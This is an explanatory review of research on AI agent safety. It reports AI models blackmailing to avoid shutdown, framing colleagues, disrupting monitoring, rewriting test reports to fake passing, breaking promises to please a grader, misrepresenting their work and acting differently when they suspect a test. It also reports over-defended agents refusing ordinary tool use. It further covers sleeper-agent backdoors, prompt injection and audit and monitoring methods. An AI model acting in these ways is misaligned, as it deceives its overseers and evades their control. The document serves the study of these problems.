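Rodríguez and colleagues obtained a direction in much the same way but interpreted it as the model's representation of how harmful a request is. They found that this representation mostly persists when tools are present. In the tool setting, a direction learned from chat still ranked a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one 76–91% of the time. Adding tools shifted activations along the direction, but no more than along random directions.

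The models' threshold for refusing was higher with tools than in chat. In chat, most models refused nearly all harmful requests, including those they read as only mildly harmful, but with tools they refused only those they read as highly harmful. Among the third of requests that a model read as least harmful, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

The two groups disagree about whether the signal weakens, but they agree that a model can detect that a request is harmful and still act on it. Making models better at recognising harm would then do little to close the gap. Neither group shows what causes the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has mostly rewarded good text, so it has not fully shaped how models choose tool calls. Rodríguez and colleagues say that the gap could equally come from pretraining, instruction tuning or training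 in tool use. If Cartagena and Teixeira are right, including tool calls in safety training should help.

### What safety training can cost an agent

Sun and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 18,749 examples. Some paired harmful requests to an agent with refusals, and others showed ordinary tool use. The model became much safer on three tests but largely stopped calling tools. Its success rate fell from 64% to 17% on a public test of tasks that take several actions, and from 86% to 65% on a test of shorter tasks.

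Compounding could explain why success fell so much more on the longer tasks. The score on short tasks fell to about 76% of its original value. If each of four steps in a longer task became less reliable by the same factor, the 64% success rate would fall to 64% × 0.76⁴, or about 21%, not far from the observed 17%. A loss that seems tolerable in a test of single calls can therefore make an agent too unreliable for real work.

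Li and Zhao argue that developers can't train a model to act safely, based partly on their experiments in *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026). These concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Li and Zhao took models trained to ignore such instructions by three published methods (StruQ, SecAlign and Meta's version of SecAlign) and gave them 97 legitimate tasks. They counted how often the agent's first action, taken before it had read any outside text, was valid, and how often the agent finished within ten steps.

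| Model and defence | Valid first action | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 23% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 95% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 98% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 24% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 54% | 1% |

Models trained with StruQ mostly produced output that the harness couldn't parse, while those trained with SecAlign often refused to use their tools. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the undefended Llama listed the folder's contents and finished in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it had no access to files and repeated this each time the harness retried, until the steps ran out.

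The defences didn't reliably make the models safer. Li and Zhao chose 289 attack prompts with few obvious warning words. The undefended Llama 3 refused 83% of them, the StruQ version 37% and the SecAlign version 27%. They conclude that the training had taught the models to react to typical attack phrases rather than to what a request would do.

Their table doesn't show that safety training must ruin an agent. Meta's version performed about one percentage point worse, though the comparison is rough because it used a slightly newer Llama. It refused 68% of attacks, compared with 80% for its own undefended base model, so it preserved tool use without improving safety on that test. Llama with StruQ got its first action wrong 77% of the time but still finished 80% of its tasks, which suggests that many of these early failures were easy to recover from.

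The share of tasks finished probably measures how often an agent stopped before running out of steps, whether or not it succeeded. For every model, that share and the share that ran out of steps add up to exactly 100%, which leaves no room for tasks that ended with the wrong result. Li and Zhao also inserted phrases resembling attacks into about 30% of the tool results, so some of the later failures were reactions to those phrases. All the models were small, and none of this training was meant to teach them to refuse harmful requests from users.

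### When training carries over

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, report a much better outcome from training in a sandbox with simulated tools. The model earned a reward on malicious requests only if it made no tool call and clearly refused. On sensitive requests, such as deleting files for an administrator, it had to ask for confirmation and then obey the answer, which the sandbox chose at random. On ordinary requests, it had to call a tool without asking, so a model that refused everything would have earned no reward on them.

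On the researchers' own test, a model with 7 billion parameters went from refusing 0.9% of malicious requests to 99.2%. Its score on a public safety test rose from 15 to 70, and its success rate on the researchers' own set of legitimate tasks rose from 56% to 97%. The paper concludes that an agent can become safer without losing its usefulness.

The results on public tests of tool use do not support this. The same 7-billion-parameter model fell from 95 to 84 on a standard test of calling the right function, and from 75 to 55 on a version built from live cases. A model twice the size fell from 95.5 to between 67 and 69 on the standard test, depending on the version of the training, and from 75 to between 32 and 42 on the live one. The reward may have caused these drops, because for an ordinary request it checked that the model made a properly formatted call, but not that it chose the right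 tool or filled in the right details. A model could learn to call tools readily and carelessly under such a reward.

Even with these losses, the training did better than a warning in the prompt. With the warning, the larger model scored slightly higher than the trained version on the public safety test (91.5 compared with 88.8), but completed only 4% of the researchers' legitimate tasks, while the trained version completed 92.5%.

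Nawal and colleagues asked whether a model needs any practice with tools. In a small pilot, they fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The examples contained no tool calls, and the later test included none of the harmful behaviours from the examples. If refusing in words and refusing in action were entirely separate, this training should not have affected how often the models fetched a page for a harmful request.

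The training had a large effect in three models. The share of harmful requests for which the model fetched the page fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, while all three still fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests. This is evidence against the strong view that nothing a model learns from text can affect its actions. But after training, Hermes 3 and Mistral Nemo still fetched pages for more than a quarter of the harmful requests, and Llama for about half.

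The other four models gave no clear result. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful fetches but also fetched the page for only 81% of harmless requests, down from 100%. Qwen 2.5 7B began to repeat fragments of tool calls, and Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool even when the request was harmless. Nawal and colleagues ran each model only once with a single training recipe, so the failures may be due more to the recipe than to the models.

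A test that counted only harmful calls would probably have ranked Granite and Mistral among the successes. A model can also give a harmful answer without making a call. Even before the extra training, Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory to another 60%.

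## Experiments on what alignment training leaves behind

Alignment training can stop a model from misbehaving in the situations it covers but change little elsewhere. An agent doing real work will meet many situations it wasn't trained for, so a developer deciding what access to give it needs to know how well the training generalises. Later training can also weaken good behaviour or introduce new kinds of bad behaviour.

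### Training on the test, or on advice

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it with three honeypots, tests that tempt a model to misbehave. One offered a chance to blackmail someone, another to sabotage research and the third to frame someone for a crime. In one version of the blackmail test, an agent with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's email and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

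The researchers considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, or whether training for other abilities had produced it. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and they think this gap was the main cause because it left the model to fall back on its alignment priors from pretraining. The model also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about a different AI.

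They first tried to fix the problem by training the model on thousands of dilemmas much like the tests. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three honeypots.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
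| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In every example behind the 15% figure, the AI resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests, yet training on these examples lowered the rate by only about a third. To get better examples, the researchers generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They deleted those instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation, while the old ones had often just ignored the temptation.

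Each advice example was an ordinary conversation in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the model what to do. The model faced no dilemma itself and had no tools, but training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching reasons works better than demonstrating good behaviour, but their own checks suggest that the quality of the answers matters at least as much as the format. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewrite helped by supplying better reasons or by removing bad advice.

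In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on the honeypot-like dilemmas brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

### How far good character carries

Before teaching the raw model to chat, Kutasov and colleagues also trained it on artificial documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. A 19% rate would still be alarming in an agent with access to real email.

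The improvement also lasted through some further training. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, and the versions already trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. But the tasks in that experiment rewarded harmlessness. Long training on coding or research tasks might have a different effect, and the researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks reward cheating.

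Another of their experiments is relevant to whether safety training should include tools. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat exercises in which users make harmful requests. The tools didn't help with the requests, and the model never worked as an agent in training. Even so, its behaviour on the honeypots improved somewhat faster than with the original exercises.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained a model on Tice and colleagues' artificial documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. The documents about misbehaving AIs made the model worse on questions close to their subject matter, but that effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason at length. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made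 little difference which set of documents was used.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a much larger effect. They trained models on documents discussing a specification, a written account of how a model should behave, and then gave them all the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the specification. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour in agent tests like Anthropic's.

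Anthropic's results may be better because its documents described the same character that later training taught the model to play. Tice and colleagues' documents were about AIs in general, so later training was less likely to build on them. The base models and tests also differed, and nobody has yet run both methods side by side. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His judgment fits the failure of training on honeypots better than the success of training on advice. Together, the two results suggest that broad improvement is possible, but that a developer can't assume it has happened without testing the model in situations very unlike those in training.

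### A behaviour planted on purpose

Safety training can only correct bad behaviour that appears during training. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, then put the models through standard safety training.

According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on all the prompts the researchers tried, but still showed the hidden behaviour in response to the real trigger.

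The usual objection is that researchers planted this behaviour deliberately. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden tendency, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one. A planted trigger may also be unusually durable, because the researchers train the model to distinguish sharply between prompts with and without the trigger. A tendency that arises by accident might be vaguer, and easier to find and train away.

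Later researchers have therefore looked for misbehaviour that arises from more ordinary training, and they have found some. In some cases, common remedies left misalignment that appeared only in particular contexts. None of these findings shows that ordinary training produces anything as precise as a planted trigger.

### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in unrelated tests. The researchers used Anthropic's own training environments, so outsiders could not tell whether the result depended on details hidden from them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's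 GPT-OSS.

The researchers trained the models on difficult programming problems and gave most of the reward for code that passed the tests. They left three ways to cheat. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, exit before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to show that everything had passed. In one version of the experiment, the researchers described these tricks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most of the training settings.

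In another version, the models were trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the tricks, and the prompt didn't mention them. Only the Olmo models learned to cheat. The table shows the Olmo models' results on the tests for wider misalignment, with two runs of each model.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
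| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

A single test accounts for most of these averages. In the first run, framing a colleague contributed nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. So learning to cheat spread to much nastier behavior, but it didn't make the models broadly malicious. Two runs of the same model could also differ by 26 points on the same test.

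Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. The average misalignment score was clearly higher for the cheating Olmo 32B. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B because the comparison model had drifted slightly towards misalignment. The documents also raised the scores of two models before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own models. Some of the misalignment may therefore have come from training on documents about cheating.

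Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a high penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A reviewer who read only that reasoning could have concluded that the training was going well. In these runs, the model showed less misalignment beyond the cheating itself than when it reasoned openly about cheating.

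### Siding with the grader

It is hard to tell why a model behaves well. A model trying to do what its developer intends and one trying to get a high score will act alike as long as the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

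Researchers made two copies of the same model. They gave one copy artificial documents saying that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They gave the other copy documents saying the reverse. Neither set showed an AI acting on these preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and checked which style they used. If both copies used the style attributed to the grader, the model was more sensitive to the grader than to the leadership.

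Giving the grader and someone else conflicting preferences was important because, in early trials with only one stated preference, models seemed to infer that everyone shared it. A model told that the grader liked double quotation marks might use them to please the user.

The measure compares the two copies. If R is how often a copy uses a feature f, G the grader and D the opposing party, then the gap is

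Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D opposes it) − logit R(G opposes f, D prefers it)

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). Using logits keeps the measure from flattening out for features that a model nearly always or almost never uses. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's stated preferences.

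The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others said the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke promise when grader was said to reward finishing | Broke promise when grader was said to reward honesty |
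|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and about 68 in the late one. The late snapshot's 87% rate was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents hadn't made it more dishonest. The 9% rate may be the worrying one, because a tester would call it a large improvement even though it depended on what the model believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a test that pressed the model to falsify reports to regulators.

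There is fairly good evidence that the method measures what it should. The researchers trained other models to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and the measure usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. But the model trained to please the user still leaned towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat. Its preference for the grader's coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on average. In a cheating version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the preference rose only from 2 to 15.

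The claim about training over time is based on a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents could also have changed the model in other ways. The snapshots had no safety training, so the figures measure behavior that such training would have to fix, not how the released o3 behaved.

This problem may be hard to fix, because training a model to be honest while a grader watches could just teach it that this grader rewards honesty. In an earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models against covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks rules or withholds information. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over significantly worse when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. Some of the good behaviour may therefore have depended on the model recognising a test.

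### Why unrewarded habits spread

No grader in the o3 run had to reward thinking about graders for that habit to grow. It only had to be more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow how a trait changes in a population under selection. Here the population is the model's possible answers. If each answer either has a trait or lacks it, the simplest form of the equation is

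change in the trait's average = Cov(w, s) / w̄

where s is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, w is how strongly training favours an answer, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if favoured answers have the trait more often than others do.

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include a guess about what the grader will check, and that attempts with a guess succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If a round of training reweights attempts in proportion to their success, the share that include a guess rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.45), or about 11.8%. Each round multiplies the odds that an attempt includes a guess by 1.2, so after 20 rounds the share is about 81%, although nobody has rewarded guessing itself. Real training algorithms are more complicated, and the advantage would change as the model improved.

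The paper first tests the idea in a model small enough to calculate everything exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits correlated with reward became more common and traits correlated with failure became rarer, while the reward stayed the same throughout. The same process can spread useful habits, such as checking one's work.

More varied training may favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare habits that work in one kind of task with reasoning about reward, which can work in all of them. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over a hundred kinds of task, a habit that suits only one kind gets a hundredth of the practice, while reasoning about reward can gain from every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win out even if it starts very rare, as long as the tasks are varied enough. Van der Weij and colleagues,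 in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), likewise predict that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

This need not conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' advice to make safety training more varied, because doing what the developer intends is also a strategy that works across environments. Variety favours general strategies over narrow ones, and which general strategy the model learns depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader rewards something the developer didn't want. More varied training could therefore help if the grading is accurate, but make things worse if the graders are exploitable. These predictions come from theory, and the o3 run didn't test them because it didn't vary the mix of tasks.

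### Harmless lessons for agents

Training can weaken safety even when there is nothing to cheat on and every example is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five safety-trained models on examples of ordinary agent work, either navigating websites or solving tasks by writing code. They then tested the models on separate sets of legitimate and harmful tasks. The table gives results before and after fine-tuning for all three models tested on the web and two of the five tested on code.

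| Model and kind of work | Legitimate tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

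Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training, but for different reasons. Qwen refused more often on the web but still completed four times as many harmful tasks, because it had become a better agent. It would have looked safer on a test that counted only refusals. Llama became a better agent and also refused less often. It completed about 35% of the harmful tasks it did not refuse before the training, and about 67% afterwards. If it had kept refusing at its old rate, this improvement would have brought it to about 46% of all the harmful tasks. It completed 62% because it also refused fewer of them.

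The loss of alignment that Hahm and colleagues describe explains only part of the result. These models could barely use the web at the start, so much of their apparent safety was incompetence. The exact figures also vary between comparisons. In a later one, Llama with the same kind of web training completed 76% of the harmful tasks and refused none.

The trained model could still refuse. Before the training, all of Llama's refusals on the web test had begun with "I cannot", and the agent examples had made such openings unlikely. When the researchers forced every response to begin with "I can't", the trained model refused all the harmful web tasks, but it also completed only 10% of the legitimate ones, down from 22%. They then had another model propose and test better openings. These raised refusals by an average of 68% for web tasks and 45% for code, while reducing performance on legitimate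 tasks by about 2%. This method works for a developer who controls the start of each response, but it does not change the model's underlying tendency.

Removing harmful examples from the training data may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned models on artificial records of agents at work, some of them written by a model that had been told to act badly. Training on these records still produced misaligned agents after the researchers filtered out the harmful actions. When the model writing the records had not been told to act badly, the result depended on which model it was. Something in the wording or the order of the tool calls may pass the tendency on, though the experiments don't identify what.

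All the training sets in that study, including an ordinary public one, lowered scores on standard tests of truthfulness, bias and other safety matters by similar amounts. The models differed much more in how badly they behaved as agents, and their general knowledge did not decline. A developer could not have identified the worst agent from either the standard safety tests or a knowledge test.

### Safety training before or after agent training

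Passing an alignment test before agent training does not show that the model will be aligned afterward. The training changes the model's weights and makes it more capable, and the model may also learn new habits from its graders. In Hahm and colleagues' web test, Llama's harmful completion rate rose from 24% before agent training to 62% after it.

Putting all the safety training at the end avoids the erosion that Hahm and colleagues found, but by then a model may have learned to pay close attention to graders and may treat safety training as another test to score well on. None of these experiments compared the two orders using the same safety and agent training, so they can't establish which is better. Kutasov and colleagues' results favour beginning early, with documents and advice about the character the developer wants, and continuing during reinforcement learning. Agent training should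 then include safety exercises with tools, because conversations alone left the gap that Anthropic found in Claude 4.

Developers still need to run a final test after improving a model's safety training. Anthropic believes that updated training environments reduced one kind of misaligned reasoning across its released models, but acknowledges that pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the problem was. Developers also have to repeat their alignment tests after any later fine-tuning, including fine-tuning by customers, even if they use only harmless examples of their own work.

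Tests during training can give an earlier warning. Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of a model for a sudden rise in how strongly it sides with its grader, which could mean the grader has begun to reward something the developer didn't intend. Finding no rise would be harder to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before models reliably acted on them, and a more capable model might realise that somebody had planted the belief.

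## Audits of finished models before they are given access

An audit has to support a decision about one particular model, usually by a deadline, whereas an experiment can vary one thing at a time. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview is an unusually informative example because the company later explained what the review had missed.

### The 24-hour gate

Anthropic's staff could use snapshots of earlier models (versions saved during training) as soon as routine tests suggested they were ready. They could even run them in coding tools that let an agent work without a person approving each step. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that Anthropic worried a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its own systems. Anthropic therefore kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and its other internal agent tools for 24 hours, and let only a small group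 test it.

Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran roughly a dozen quick checks in parallel. They included:

- a larger version of Anthropic's automated audit, in which another model plays the users and tries to draw out bad behaviour
- the same audit with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed
- tests of the skills that a model would need to get around safeguards
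- checks for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities
- a measure of how much the model can work out in a single forward pass, the computation behind one token, without writing any reasoning down
- a replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding agents, with a monitor reviewing what the model did
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
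- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning lasting aims that conflict with the developer's. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it. The team combined the results into a single recommendation to go ahead, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

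There were also warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. It could also work out more without writing anything down, so it was more plausible that it could plan something that wouldn't show up in its written reasoning. It sometimes misrepresented its work by inventing steps or inputs, or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic judged that the model's competence made these things harder to detect, but not impossible.

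None of this contradicts the main finding, because a model can lie about a proof without having a long-term aim. But the finding was narrower than the decision it supported. After Anthropic lifted the block, the model sometimes took reckless shortcuts to finish tasks staff had given it, and Anthropic is fairly confident that no hidden goal lay behind them. The audit's main finding was probably correct, but the audit gave little warning of these shortcuts.

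### Why the gate missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the model that plays the users in an automated audit can't easily simulate a very long working session, and the worst behaviours were so rare that only a large number of sessions would reveal them. Second, limiting access to a few people also limited the variety of situations the tested model encountered. Third, testers had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

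More time would have allowed more sessions and subtler tests, but it would have helped less with variety. Any audit done before people get access has this problem, because the people whose ordinary work would test the model most realistically can't use it yet. The replayed prompts partly solved this, but staff had written them for earlier models. Staff went on to give Mythos Preview more access and check on it less often, and old prompts can't include the harder jobs that people think of once they have a better model.

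Other checks also fell short. Anthropic had seen loosely similar cheating during training but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real work, and its automated audits throughout training had the same trouble with long sessions. It now plans to rehearse the checks on an earlier snapshot and run more of them inside the harnesses that staff use. It still thinks the gate was worth having and said it would use it again for future models. That seems reasonable for a check that takes a day, since it would probably have caught a model that readily stole cryptographic keys.

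### Better on average, worse at the extreme

In April 2026, Anthropic said Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model yet on essentially every measure, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

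A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, especially if it is good at hacking. It often solves problems in ways its users wouldn't have thought of, so they are less likely to notice when something is wrong. Because it usually does well, users also have a reason to give it more access and supervise it less.

A newer model can fail less often than an older one and still have a higher total expected damage. Suppose the older model fails once in 1,000 tasks and does $100 of damage each time, so its expected damage is 10 cents a task. The newer model fails only once in 10,000 tasks but does $10,000 of damage each time, so its expected damage is $1 a task. If people also give the newer model five times as many tasks, its total expected damage is 50 times higher.

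The test results for Mythos Preview were mostly very good. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, misuse attempts succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. The model did worse in some unusual situations. When outside testers started it partway through a session in which it appeared to have already sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to carry on. Early versions also acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when the testing company Andon Labs told them to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting.

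Every assessment that separated a model's choices from its abilities rated all versions of Mythos Preview as less risky than Opus 4.6, including the early versions responsible for the most severe incidents. A reviewer who ranked the two models by alignment scores alone would have given wider access to the one whose rare failures did more damage.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, tries to allow for this. It estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to get past monitoring and security. It then applies both estimates to six routes to serious harm, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of a later model. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

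The case for that rating rests partly on earlier models, which had shown no sign of hidden goals in heavy use. Anthropic thought its methods had changed little enough for this to be some evidence about Mythos Preview, but gave the argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was larger. Anthropic could not rely on limited access, because the model already had the opportunity to take most of the actions on the list. The company also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered these tolerable for Mythos Preview but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

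### Measuring unspoken suspicion

A model can suspect it is being tested without writing this down, so Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview's activations as well as its text.

The researchers first removed audit scenarios that openly mentioned tests or monitoring. They then used an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary English. They applied it at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming answer. They graded the descriptions for signs that the model was aware of being tested, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

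In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its written reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a safety evaluation and a manipulative user.

Anthropic's headline figure is that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, though this share depends heavily on what one counts.

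| Setting | Unit counted | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Single turns | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Automated audit | Separate conversations, as the model sees them | About 29%, unspoken awareness only |
| Automated audit | Whole investigations, which can contain several conversations | More than half |
| Real internal coding work | Single turns | About 0.3% |

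A longer transcript is more likely to contain at least one sign. If every turn had an independent 7.6% chance, a four-turn conversation would contain a sign about 27% of the time (1 − 0.924⁴), and a five-turn conversation about 33%. Some investigations also ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation more openly, which raised the figure for whole investigations.

The fair comparison is therefore between 7.6% in the audits and 0.3% in real work (seven turns out of about 2,700), since both figures count turns. This large gap suggests that the audits often seemed artificial to the model, and that the verbalizer wasn't just finding suspicion everywhere. But routine coding differs from a high-stakes dilemma in many other ways. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in high-stakes real work, which nobody has measured.

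The model's suspicion was also especially common in important scenarios about shutdown, great autonomy in high-stakes situations, and agents discovering something unethical or dangerous during a routine task. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others.

The 29% figure is better treated as a rough estimate. The researchers built a second detector by comparing activations on ordinary descriptions of a situation with those on descriptions that called it a test. Its results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's, so at least one of the two is probably not measuring what it was meant to.

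### Suppressing the suspicion

An auditor can know how often a model suspects a test without knowing whether the suspicion improves its behaviour. To find out, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this suspicion in an early version of Mythos Preview and ran the audit again.

The researchers made three directions in the model's activations, each from a pair of similar descriptions. The first pair contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't. The second contrasted monitored output with unmonitored output, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. They then pushed the model's activations away from each direction in turn. Because any interference with a model's activations might make it behave worse, they also tested control directions made from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as a train arriving at a station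 and a train leaving one.

With its suspicion suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Scores for deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any interference.

This is better evidence than the 29% figure, because it tests whether suspicion affects behaviour. It suggests that the ordinary audit made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but did not miss anything dramatic. However, the researchers could suppress the suspicion only weakly before the model's output began to break down, so some probably remained. The experiment also used the same kind of audit that had trouble imitating long working sessions, so it may have missed behaviour that appears only in such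 sessions, however little the model suspected.

### Later models and the risk rating

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. The system cards for this model and its September successor, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have no section on a 24-hour gate. Both cards describe monitored internal use but don't make clear whether Anthropic repeated the gate or changed it.

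Mythos 5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview in Anthropic's overall judgement of alignment, and on several tests of agents it was clearly less cautious.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| Legitimate or dual-use security requests completed | 91.1% | 99.6% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| Attacks through web pages that succeeded, no safeguards | 5.9% | 29.7% |
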